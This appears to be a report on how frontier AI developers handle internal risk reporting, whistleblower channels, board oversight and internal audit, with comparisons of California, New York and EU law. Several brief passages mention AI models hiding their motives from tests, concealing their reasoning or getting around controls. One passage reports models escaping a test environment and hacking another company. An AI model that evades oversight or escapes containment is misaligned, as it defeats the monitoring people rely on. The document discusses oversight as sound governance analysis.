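The guide treats harm as possible only when all three factors are present. A developer could argue that a highly capable model is safe because it has no access to anything important, or because good monitoring would stop it. Separating the factors helps a reader find the weak point in such an argument, but the factors can influence one another. A model that is very good at hacking may create its own opportunity, and one that recognises tests may hide its motives. The developer should explain why the factor it says is absent would still be absent if the model were more capable than expected.

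The guide recommends using a confidential annex to send regulators the material on insiders, including how the company guards against them, because a dishonest employee could use it to find gaps in the defences. The same reasoning would justify withholding it from most staff, even though employees are supposed to help check the report. A government official might then know more about that part of the risk than a researcher who uses the model every day.

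Anthropic covers its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, who criticised the company's draft proposals for a federal AI law, argued that its legal framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the documents a regulator can enforce may contain fewer promises about internal models than the voluntary policy.

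### Careful writing and legal caution

An engineer has a reason to do a calculation carefully if they expect METR to check it, but a reason to leave it out if they expect an opponent's lawyer to read it in court. The evidence includes examples of both effects.

The revisions that followed METR's reviews suggest that expert readers improve a report. The August report contains damaging facts, including a serious failure of safeguards. thezvi had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed alarming information. His approval depends on the assumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. People who read only the public version cannot test this assumption.

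In an earlier case, from October 2024, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, so they could have underestimated the danger. Its internal Capability Report had already recorded this limitation, so staff were apparently willing to put a weakness in writing. The company published it later, after reviewing how well it had followed its policy.

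Lawsuits create a stronger incentive to keep quiet. In American courts, a procedure called discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including drafts and messages not written for outsiders. Legal privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks advice from a lawyer. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, but a company may be tempted to involve lawyers in research so that it can later try to withhold the findings.

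In the best-known recent example, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about research on children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had interfered with what researchers could study and record. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since the start of 2022.

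The following month, Judge Yvonne Williams examined a related dispute in the District of Columbia's case against Meta over harm to young users. She found that company lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings to limit Meta's liability. She ruled that privilege did not protect these communications, because it does not cover legal advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. Meta replied that these were routine discussions with lawyers and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling decided only who could see the documents and left open whether Meta was liable for the alleged harm.

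Meta's case is evidence that legal exposure can affect what researchers write, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also concerns social media and virtual reality, not assessments of frontier models. But AI companies have similar reasons for caution. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If an internal report contradicts a public one, it could become evidence that the company misled people. The honest way to avoid this is to correct the public report, but a company could also make the internal report vaguer.

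Claude's review raises the same problem, because the model searched staff messages and the company then published the resulting account of an argument among senior people. Employees who expect this to happen again may express their doubts more carefully or discuss them by phone. Future reviews would then find less disagreement even if just as much existed. Anthropic could reduce this effect by telling staff in advance which channels the model will read and by never publishing anything that identifies a speaker.

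Companies still need legal advice about risk reports. A lawyer may rightly point out that an engineer has called something illegal without knowing the law, or that a document contains personal data. But it is safer to keep the factual record separate from the legal advice. Engineers would record what they tested and what happened, and lawyers would write their own memo about the consequences. If a lawyer wanted to change the factual record, the researcher who did the work would have to agree that the revised version was still accurate, and the earlier draft would stay on file. Some companies would resist this, probably because it would leave more for an opponent to find in discovery.

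## How can an employee raise a risk, and what happens to the report?

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer finds that the software that monitors an internal model has been off for nine days. Her manager agrees that this is serious but wants to deal with it after next week's launch. She could accept the delay, go to someone else in the company, or go to a regulator or a journalist. Companies write rules for situations like this.

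A reporting channel is a set way for an employee to take a concern to someone else in the company, either by name or anonymously. Most concerns don't need one. OpenAI tells its staff that ordinary discussions about research and launches are often the best place to raise a safety concern, because judging it takes a lot of background knowledge. The channel is for when those discussions have failed or the employee is afraid to start one.

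Until recently, outsiders could not read the rules of most of these channels. In July 2025, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German group that supports whistleblowers, wrote that OpenAI was the only frontier developer to have published its policy. OpenAI did so after revelations about its non-disparagement clauses, which restricted what former employees could say about the company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic has since published a policy that covers part of the subject.

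### From the first report to the board

The researcher first has to find out which rules cover her concern. Anthropic's published process is for suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the process does not cover other misconduct or breaches of the law, which Anthropic handles under separate policies. The broken monitor would probably count as noncompliance. Anthropic must report departures from the safeguards it has described, so an outage that nobody recorded could break the policy. But a researcher who thought the monitor had always been too weak might have no noncompliance to report, because the company would be doing what it had promised.

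OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, is broader. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, and gives "inadequate mitigations" as an example. The policy lists failure to follow the *Preparedness Framework* as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct, which has a separate procedure. The researcher may not know whether somebody switched the monitor off on purpose, but the answer affects how OpenAI investigates.

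The employee then chooses a recipient. At Anthropic, the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Without this rule, a complaint about a bad approval could go to the officer who approved it. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.

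At OpenAI, she could take a safety concern to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The Compliance team also manages the line, so the same team receives the report either way. OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify a reporter, and it can ask the reporter questions without learning who they are. Anonymity is weaker in a small team. If only four people knew that the monitor was off, a manager who hears about the report can narrow the reporter down to those four.

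When an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. A safety concern gets a lighter review, which OpenAI writes is "not considered a formal investigation". The Compliance team and relevant experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is already happening, or take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

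This makes some sense because many safety disputes are honest disagreements about evidence, which a compliance officer can't settle by interviewing witnesses. But the review helps little when the right people have all the facts and still decide badly. For example, it could end on finding that a senior executive knew about the outage and approved the launch anyway.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. It may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those about retaliation, to ask whether anyone has punished them. The main text of OpenAI's policy sets no time limit for safety concerns, and the company promises there only to tell the reporter when the review is over. This seems backwards, because a month's delay is riskier when a model is running without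 a monitor than when someone has padded an expense claim. In its scaling policy, Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, correct confirmed problems and document its findings, but not to reply to the reporter.

Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on all reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not", so executives cannot keep a complaint from the directors by finding it unsubstantiated. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. OpenAI's policy lets the people handling a report decide whether to inform the Audit Committee about serious misconduct and the Safety and Security Committee about safety concerns.

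AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent its criticisms to OpenAI's leadership, so it was partly judging OpenAI's response to those criticisms. It also had few published policies to compare with OpenAI's.

### Why a second route matters

Suppose a concern has to pass through three managers to reach the chief executive, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on. Its chance of reaching the chief executive is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. About two thirds of concerns get lost, even though each manager passes on most of the concerns they receive.

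If the company adds a direct route that works half the time, independently of the managers, a concern fails to reach the top only if both routes fail. The probability of that is 0.66 × 0.5, or about 33%, so the concern has about a 67% chance of getting through. Without the second route, every manager would have to pass on nearly 88% of concerns to achieve the same result.

The gain depends on the two routes being independent. If the person who receives the direct report asks the same managers for their opinion, the direct route may fail in the cases where those managers blocked the concern. In the extreme case, where the direct route works every time the managers would have passed the concern on anyway, the combined chance of success is only 50%. Anthropic's rule about an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer helps keep the routes separate. OpenAI's safety route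 is less independent if the experts the Compliance team consults work for the people who made the disputed decision.

### What California requires

California's *SB 53* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports from "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules.

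The company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and what it has done in response. If the report was anonymous, the company needs something like an online mailbox that the reporter can return to. OpenAI must therefore do more for reports the law covers than send the single message promised in the main text of its policy. But the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send monthly updates for a year saying that it is still investigating.

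At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply to that person. If the company shared reports only once a quarter, a report that arrived at a random point in the quarter would wait six and a half weeks on average.

The ban on retaliation covers smaller frontier developers too. It protects a covered employee who goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that the report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway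 for legitimate reasons. This rule is valuable because retaliation can easily look like ordinary management. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wants to punish someone would probably describe the punishment in those words.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the Act as an improvement but identifies several gaps. The definition of a covered employee is unclear, so a court could include almost anyone who works on information security, or only specialists in catastrophic risk. Contractors have no protection, although companies often use them to test models. The Act also lets employees use the channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore follow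 the procedure correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

Penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many serious problems. It covers only the risk that a single incident will kill or badly injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. In that incident, the model must also help create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The invented health chatbot could give 15,000 dangerous answers a day and still not qualify, since the harm would come from thousands of separate conversations.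 An engineer at the chatbot's company would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a danger only if they suspect it breaks the law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's lawmakers copied much of SB 53 but left out the internal channel. The bill that became the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally had a section on employees' protections, rights and obligations, but the amended Act does not. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the section, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment had already done so.

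The Act does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to a new state office, and an employee could presumably do so. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. New York's general whistleblower law also still applies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and dangers to even a single person, so the engineer worried about the health chatbot might have better protection in New York than in California.

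The European Union's main whistleblower law is a 2019 directive that covers companies in every industry. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report violations of that Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
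|---|---|---|---|
| Is an internal channel compulsory? | Yes, for large frontier developers | No | Yes, for companies with at least 50 workers |
| Must it accept anonymous reports? | Yes | No channel required | Member states decide |
| Who has protection? | Mainly staff who work on safety incidents; other employees under general law | Nobody under the Act; workers under general law | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help the reporter |
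| What can they report? | Catastrophic risks and violations of the Act | Anyone can report critical safety incidents to the state | Breaches of EU law in the areas the directive covers |
| What does the reporter hear? | An update every month | No rule | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback in three months |
| What must directors receive? | Reports and responses every quarter | No rule | No fixed schedule |

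European law protects far more people than SB 53, and it can also protect those who go public. OpenAI explains in an appendix for its European staff that this protection may apply if the employee has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. SB 53 has no comparable protection for going public, but it lets covered employees in California report a catastrophic risk even if no rule has been broken, while the European directive mostly protects reports about breaches of law.

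### Do internal channels reduce harm?

No study has measured whether a reporting channel makes an AI company safer. The best evidence on internal channels comes from American companies in general. Since 2002, US law has required the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, and many companies hire an outside firm to run the hotline. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's 2020 paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, uses the records of one such firm, NAVEX Global.

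Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. They summarized their results in Harvard Business Review in 2018, based on more than 1.2 million reports. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of the reporting system, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlements over three years.

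This is a correlation, and the channels may not have caused the difference. Well-run companies may encourage people to speak up and also break fewer laws for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for characteristics such as size and profitability but could not measure everything that makes a company well run. But companies with more misconduct should receive more complaints, which would tend to hide any benefit of the channels. All the companies were also customers of one supplier, so the result may not hold at other companies.

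The result is even harder to apply to AI. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft or false accounts, where an investigator can usually establish what happened and use a known rule to decide whether it was wrong. When a researcher suspects that a model hides its reasoning, an investigator may be unable to do either. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success for rare disasters, because a company can run a 1% risk of catastrophe for years without anyone suing. Still, the study gives managers a good reason not to treat a lack of hotline reports as proof that all is well, and not to reward a department for having few complaints.

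### Why employees stay silent

A reporting channel can't pass on concerns that employees keep to themselves. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Some feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers, that relationships would suffer or that the boss would punish them. Others thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small, and the question covered any time the employees could remember, so the study cannot show how often people stay silent.

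Some silence comes from unwritten rules that employees bring from earlier jobs. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified several, including beliefs that one should not go over the boss's head, embarrass the boss in public or speak without solid data or a solution. All of these make AI risks harder to report. An employee who has seen a model do something strange twice has no solid data and probably no solution, and using a second reporting route means going over the boss's head.

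Employees at AI companies may have other reasons to stay silent. Many own shares in their employer and would lose money if a launch failed. The Institute for Law & AI adds that married couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, and that SB 53, unlike the European directive, does not protect a reporter's family.

Suppose, still using invented probabilities, that only 40% of employees who notice a problem mention it to anyone. With both routes open, about 27 of every 100 problems reach the top, another 13 are mentioned but don't get that far, and the remaining 60 are never mentioned. Such a company would gain more from encouraging people to speak than from perfecting its hotline. Promising not to retaliate addresses only one of the fears in Milliken's interviews. To persuade employees who think reports are useless, a company could regularly tell all staff, without names, what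 recent reports were about and what it did about them.

### When staff go outside the company

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found in late 2023 that he could get around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator Copilot Designer. According to CNBC, he reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. In March 2024, he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. According to Longterm Wiki, he complained that the product was creating harmful images, including sexualised violence and images of minors.

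Microsoft replied that it had strong internal channels for such problems and encouraged employees to use them, which was a weak answer to someone who already had. Within days of the letters and CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that had produced the images. The timing suggests that publicity led to the changes after months of internal reports had not, although Microsoft may already have been working on them. The case also shows a problem that arises when one company builds products on another's model, since each company can refer the employee to the other.

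Three months later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and other frontier developers published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because these laws focus on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for employees who go public after other routes have failed.

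OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met part of the demand, but its reports went to OpenAI's own staff, not an independent body. Companies and lawmakers have since granted some of the other requests. Anthropic's scaling policy rules out non-disparagement terms that would stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and SB 53 now protects reports to the attorney general about risks that break no law. OpenAI still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

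Dissent spread much further in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met to discuss what to do, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". One of his former colleagues wrote "Jacob took the group chat public" in a message to others at the company.

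AI workers urged executives to pause development, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Several spoke publicly under their own names while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged workers who stayed at their companies to consider how to use their leverage.

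Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress. Both executives publicly accepted much of the argument, but people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared that agreeing to pause together could break competition law.

Coxon's complaint would have fitted badly into Anthropic's noncompliance process. An investigator can check whether the company followed its policy, but he objected to building the technology so fast at all, which the policy allows. OpenAI would accept such a concern under its procedure, then probably classify it as a decision that the right people had already made. Better hotlines would not remove this kind of disagreement. A company might deal with it more honestly by holding an internal debate that executives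 had to answer in writing, even if they rejected the staff's conclusion.

In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on concerns about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to them, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some wanted training to stop entirely. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The article is good evidence of a serious dispute, but because its sources were anonymous and included people outside the companies, it cannot show what share of employees agreed.

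An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson said whether the employees had first used an internal channel, or whether anyone had answered them.

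## What do boards see, and who checks that it is true?

A company's board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives and their staff manage it from day to day. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what the executives tell them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes this as a principal-agent problem: the executives act for a board that cannot easily see what they are doing. They may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. The board can replace the chief executive, but it is unlikely to do so over a problem it doesn't know about.

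Silence from management is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that executives would tell the board about such a problem 60% of the time. If the executives report nothing, the chance that a problem exists is still about 9%. Suppose also that an independent checker would find half of the problems the executives don't report. If the checker also reports nothing, the chance falls to just under 5%. But if the checker finds only what the executives would have reported anyway, the chance stays at 9%.

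### What Delaware law expects of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have done more than any other US courts to define directors' duties. The main case on oversight, from 1996, concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million over payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to the board.

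Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports.

Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on. The shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that they used bad judgement. Because they sue on the company's behalf, they usually also have to persuade the court early on that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. At that point they have seen few of the company's documents.

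In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed shareholders to continue suing the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, over a listeria outbreak that had killed three people. Blue Bell had managers in charge of food safety, and some of them had seen test results showing listeria in its plants. But the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule that managers must pass on such results. The shareholders had obtained the minutes of board meetings, which recorded no discussion of the warnings. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the directors needed their own system for monitoring it. The ruling did not decide whether the directors were liable, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

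In January 2023, a Delaware court extended the duty to executives in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Within their own areas, executives must make a good-faith effort to gather the information they need and to report serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. In March, the court dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings, and the claim against the executive failed along with them.

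Like Blue Bell, a frontier developer depends on one kind of product for nearly all its business, so a court might well consider model safety mission critical. But Delaware's courts have mostly applied the duty to breaches of the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the court refused to hold directors liable for failing to see a business risk. A dangerous model may break no law. However, California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a board that knowingly ignored breaches of its company's framework would be ignoring a legal duty.

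Even where the duty applies, it requires little of directors. The directors of the invented company with the health chatbot read in a board paper that testing was complete and that management was "addressing the issues identified". That paper could help them in court because it shows that the company had a reporting system, even though nobody could learn from it that the chatbot had told a user with chest pain to wait.

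### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, said in a podcast in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She was evidently speaking of the outside directors, since Sam Altman and two other executives were also on the board when the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, making it nearly impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked.

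The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described one such case in 2025. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The joint safety board was a group of OpenAI and Microsoft staff who reviewed releases of powerful models. Toner asked for proof and found that the group had approved only one of the three.

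Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the group's approval. According to Hagey, the outside directors found out when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the test during the meeting.

Microsoft at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. After the newspaper published its article in June 2024, Microsoft corrected this, saying that a small test had included results from an early version of the model. It confirmed that the joint safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said that approval came later.

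OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner and other directors resigned. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

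Bret Taylor, the new chair, and his fellow director Larry Summers cited these findings when they rejected the former directors' criticisms. They added that ChatGPT had been a research project based on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

WilmerHale's finding is about why the board dismissed Altman, and it is compatible with Toner's account. Directors who receive false information about safety processes may lose trust in a chief executive without believing that any product is unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers checked what the board had heard about those processes. Toner has an interest in justifying the dismissal, and the new directors have an interest in defending the company they took over. The allegation about the Indian test is the best supported, because Microsoft confirmed the main fact after first denying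 it.

The reply about ChatGPT is partly reasonable, since an executive in November 2022 could honestly have thought the launch too minor for the board. But the launch became one of the most important events in the company's history, which shows that executives can misjudge what directors will need to know. A written rule, such as notice to the board before any new public product, would have removed the need to guess.

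### What OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust can see now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions and require executives to provide reports and other information. The *Preparedness Framework* also lets the board reverse those decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the non-profit foundation that controls the company and could order safety measures, including halting a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the operating company's board but may attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

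Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receives specified documents, such as Risk Reports and internal criticism of them. It also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business.

OpenAI's committee has the broader right to information, but that right is useful only if its members know what to ask about. No director would have thought to ask whether Microsoft was testing an unapproved model in India. Anthropic's trust receives documents without having to ask, but only those on the list, and it still depends on employees having written them honestly. Either body would benefit from having someone look for problems on its behalf.

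### Three lines

Many companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body. The first line is the teams that build and sell products. They own the risks because they create them and can change the product. The second line is a separate risk function that gives those teams expert help, monitors them and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board, usually through a committee of directors.

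At the health chatbot company, the product team would own the risk of dangerous advice and build the dosage filter. The risk function might object that the filter doesn't stop dangerous advice about chest pain. Internal audit would ask whether anyone had answered the objection, whether the pass rate in the launch review matched the transcripts, and why the board paper left out both the objection and the pass rate. It would not normally test the chatbot a third time.

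The head of the risk function tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. In Schuett's example, the auditor might report that "their method for evaluating risks is flawed". Outside auditors and regulators add further checks. A board may tire of receiving many uncoordinated reports, and some risks can still go unexamined because each reviewer assumes another has covered them.

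An internal audit function is permanent and examines how the company manages all its risks, including whether its reviews of AI systems work. The internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 is one such review, in which company auditors examine a single AI system before launch.

Frontier developers fit the model only roughly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a risk function, since it reviews other people's findings and makes recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves decisions about models and oversees the policy that governs them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could not determine whether this officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them. An officer who does both would sometimes have to challenge their own decisions.

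### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function of this kind. His main argument for having one is that flawed safety work can go unnoticed if nobody has the job of looking for flaws. A developer may not test for a capability, or its researchers may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and question convenient interpretations. They could also hire outsiders to try to break into the company's systems.

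Auditors could also check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Pausing a model is expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. They may fill in the required documents without doing the work properly. An auditor who attends meetings, interviews staff and reads records has a reasonable chance of noticing whether they have.

The board would then have a source of information that does not pass through the chief executive. Schuett does not claim that this would have prevented OpenAI's crisis, because many of the facts are still unknown. The approvals for GPT-4 are a more promising example. Toner had to check Altman's statement herself, but an auditor with access to the joint safety board's records could have checked it routinely.

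Internal audit could also receive concerns from employees. The researcher whose manager wants to ignore a broken monitor until after the launch could report it to someone who works for neither that manager nor the chief executive. Schuett acknowledges that auditors do not usually do this, but it would give staff a second route more independent than one run by management.

Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The evidence is mostly correlational, and nobody has measured the effect at a frontier developer.

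### Cost, scarce expertise and capture

Audits take up senior researchers' time and may delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit might have added weeks or months if it had found serious faults in the methods. He also argues that rushed releases are expensive, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example only weakly supports his case, because auditors who examine risk management would not necessarily catch a wrong answer in a demonstration.

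Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Auditors traditionally come from finance, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer. A company can teach auditors about AI or teach AI specialists to audit, and Schuett recommends doing some of both. An AI specialist who moves from a safety team may know where to look for problems, but should not audit controls they recently helped design.

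The most serious objection to internal audit is that executives may capture it. Internal auditors are formally independent of executives but share offices with them, need their cooperation and may hope for a job under them later. If executives can persuade the auditors to soften their findings, the board may be worse off than with no internal audit, because it will trust a report that adds no information. Directors can reduce this danger by deciding for themselves who leads internal audit, how much that person earns and when to dismiss them. They should also meet the head of internal audit without executives present. Schuett recommends outside auditors as well, since no internal unit can be entirely independent.

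These objections affect how a company should set up internal audit more than whether it should do so. Even a small team with little knowledge of machine learning could check that required approvals took place.

### How a developer could set up internal audit

In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not specify who does the checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines four choices a company would face.

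| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | Models; the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as who can approve a release | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but cost the most and go out of date fastest |
| Who does the work | Employees; an internal head of audit with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees know the company and keep its secrets, but outsiders look more independent |
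| How often | Every year; two to four times a year; after an unexpected event; continuously, with software | Frequent audits stay current but take more time from safety and engineering staff |
| What auditors can see | Policies and organisation charts; written procedures; interviews and incident records; logs, test results and model weights | More access allows firmer conclusions but increases the damage from a leak |

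Auditing governance alone is cheap but can give false comfort. When hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017, it had written policies for handling incidents and a register of its risks, but it had not repaired the known flaw they used to get in. An auditor who read only the policies might have found little wrong. Testing only the technical controls is not enough either, because the auditor cannot tell whether the right people decided to release a model.

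Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can call on outside specialists. The head can keep the most sensitive material inside the company, and the specialists supply skills the company lacks. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo first outsourced all its internal audit, then shared the work with an outside firm, and by 2024 did most of it with its own staff.

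Internal auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year. Frontier developers were releasing major models roughly every 110 days when the paper appeared, so more than three releases could pass between audits. Yearly audits suit approval rules and board oversight, which change slowly, but automated checks would be more useful for monitoring software that engineers update every week. If an incident occurs between audits, even a focused review can take six to eight weeks, which is slow for a company that suspects a model is getting around its controls.

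Access limits what an auditor can conclude. Auditors who see only a company's written procedures can judge whether a control is well designed, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow it. When auditors lack the evidence for more, professional standards allow them to give only "limited assurance". That phrase matters to directors because it may mean that the auditors never saw the system at work.

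### What the published frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study of twelve companies, included several questions about the board. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored each published framework from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary one. The table shows some of the companies' scores on reporting risk to senior management and the board, on internal audit, and on having a board committee that oversees risk.

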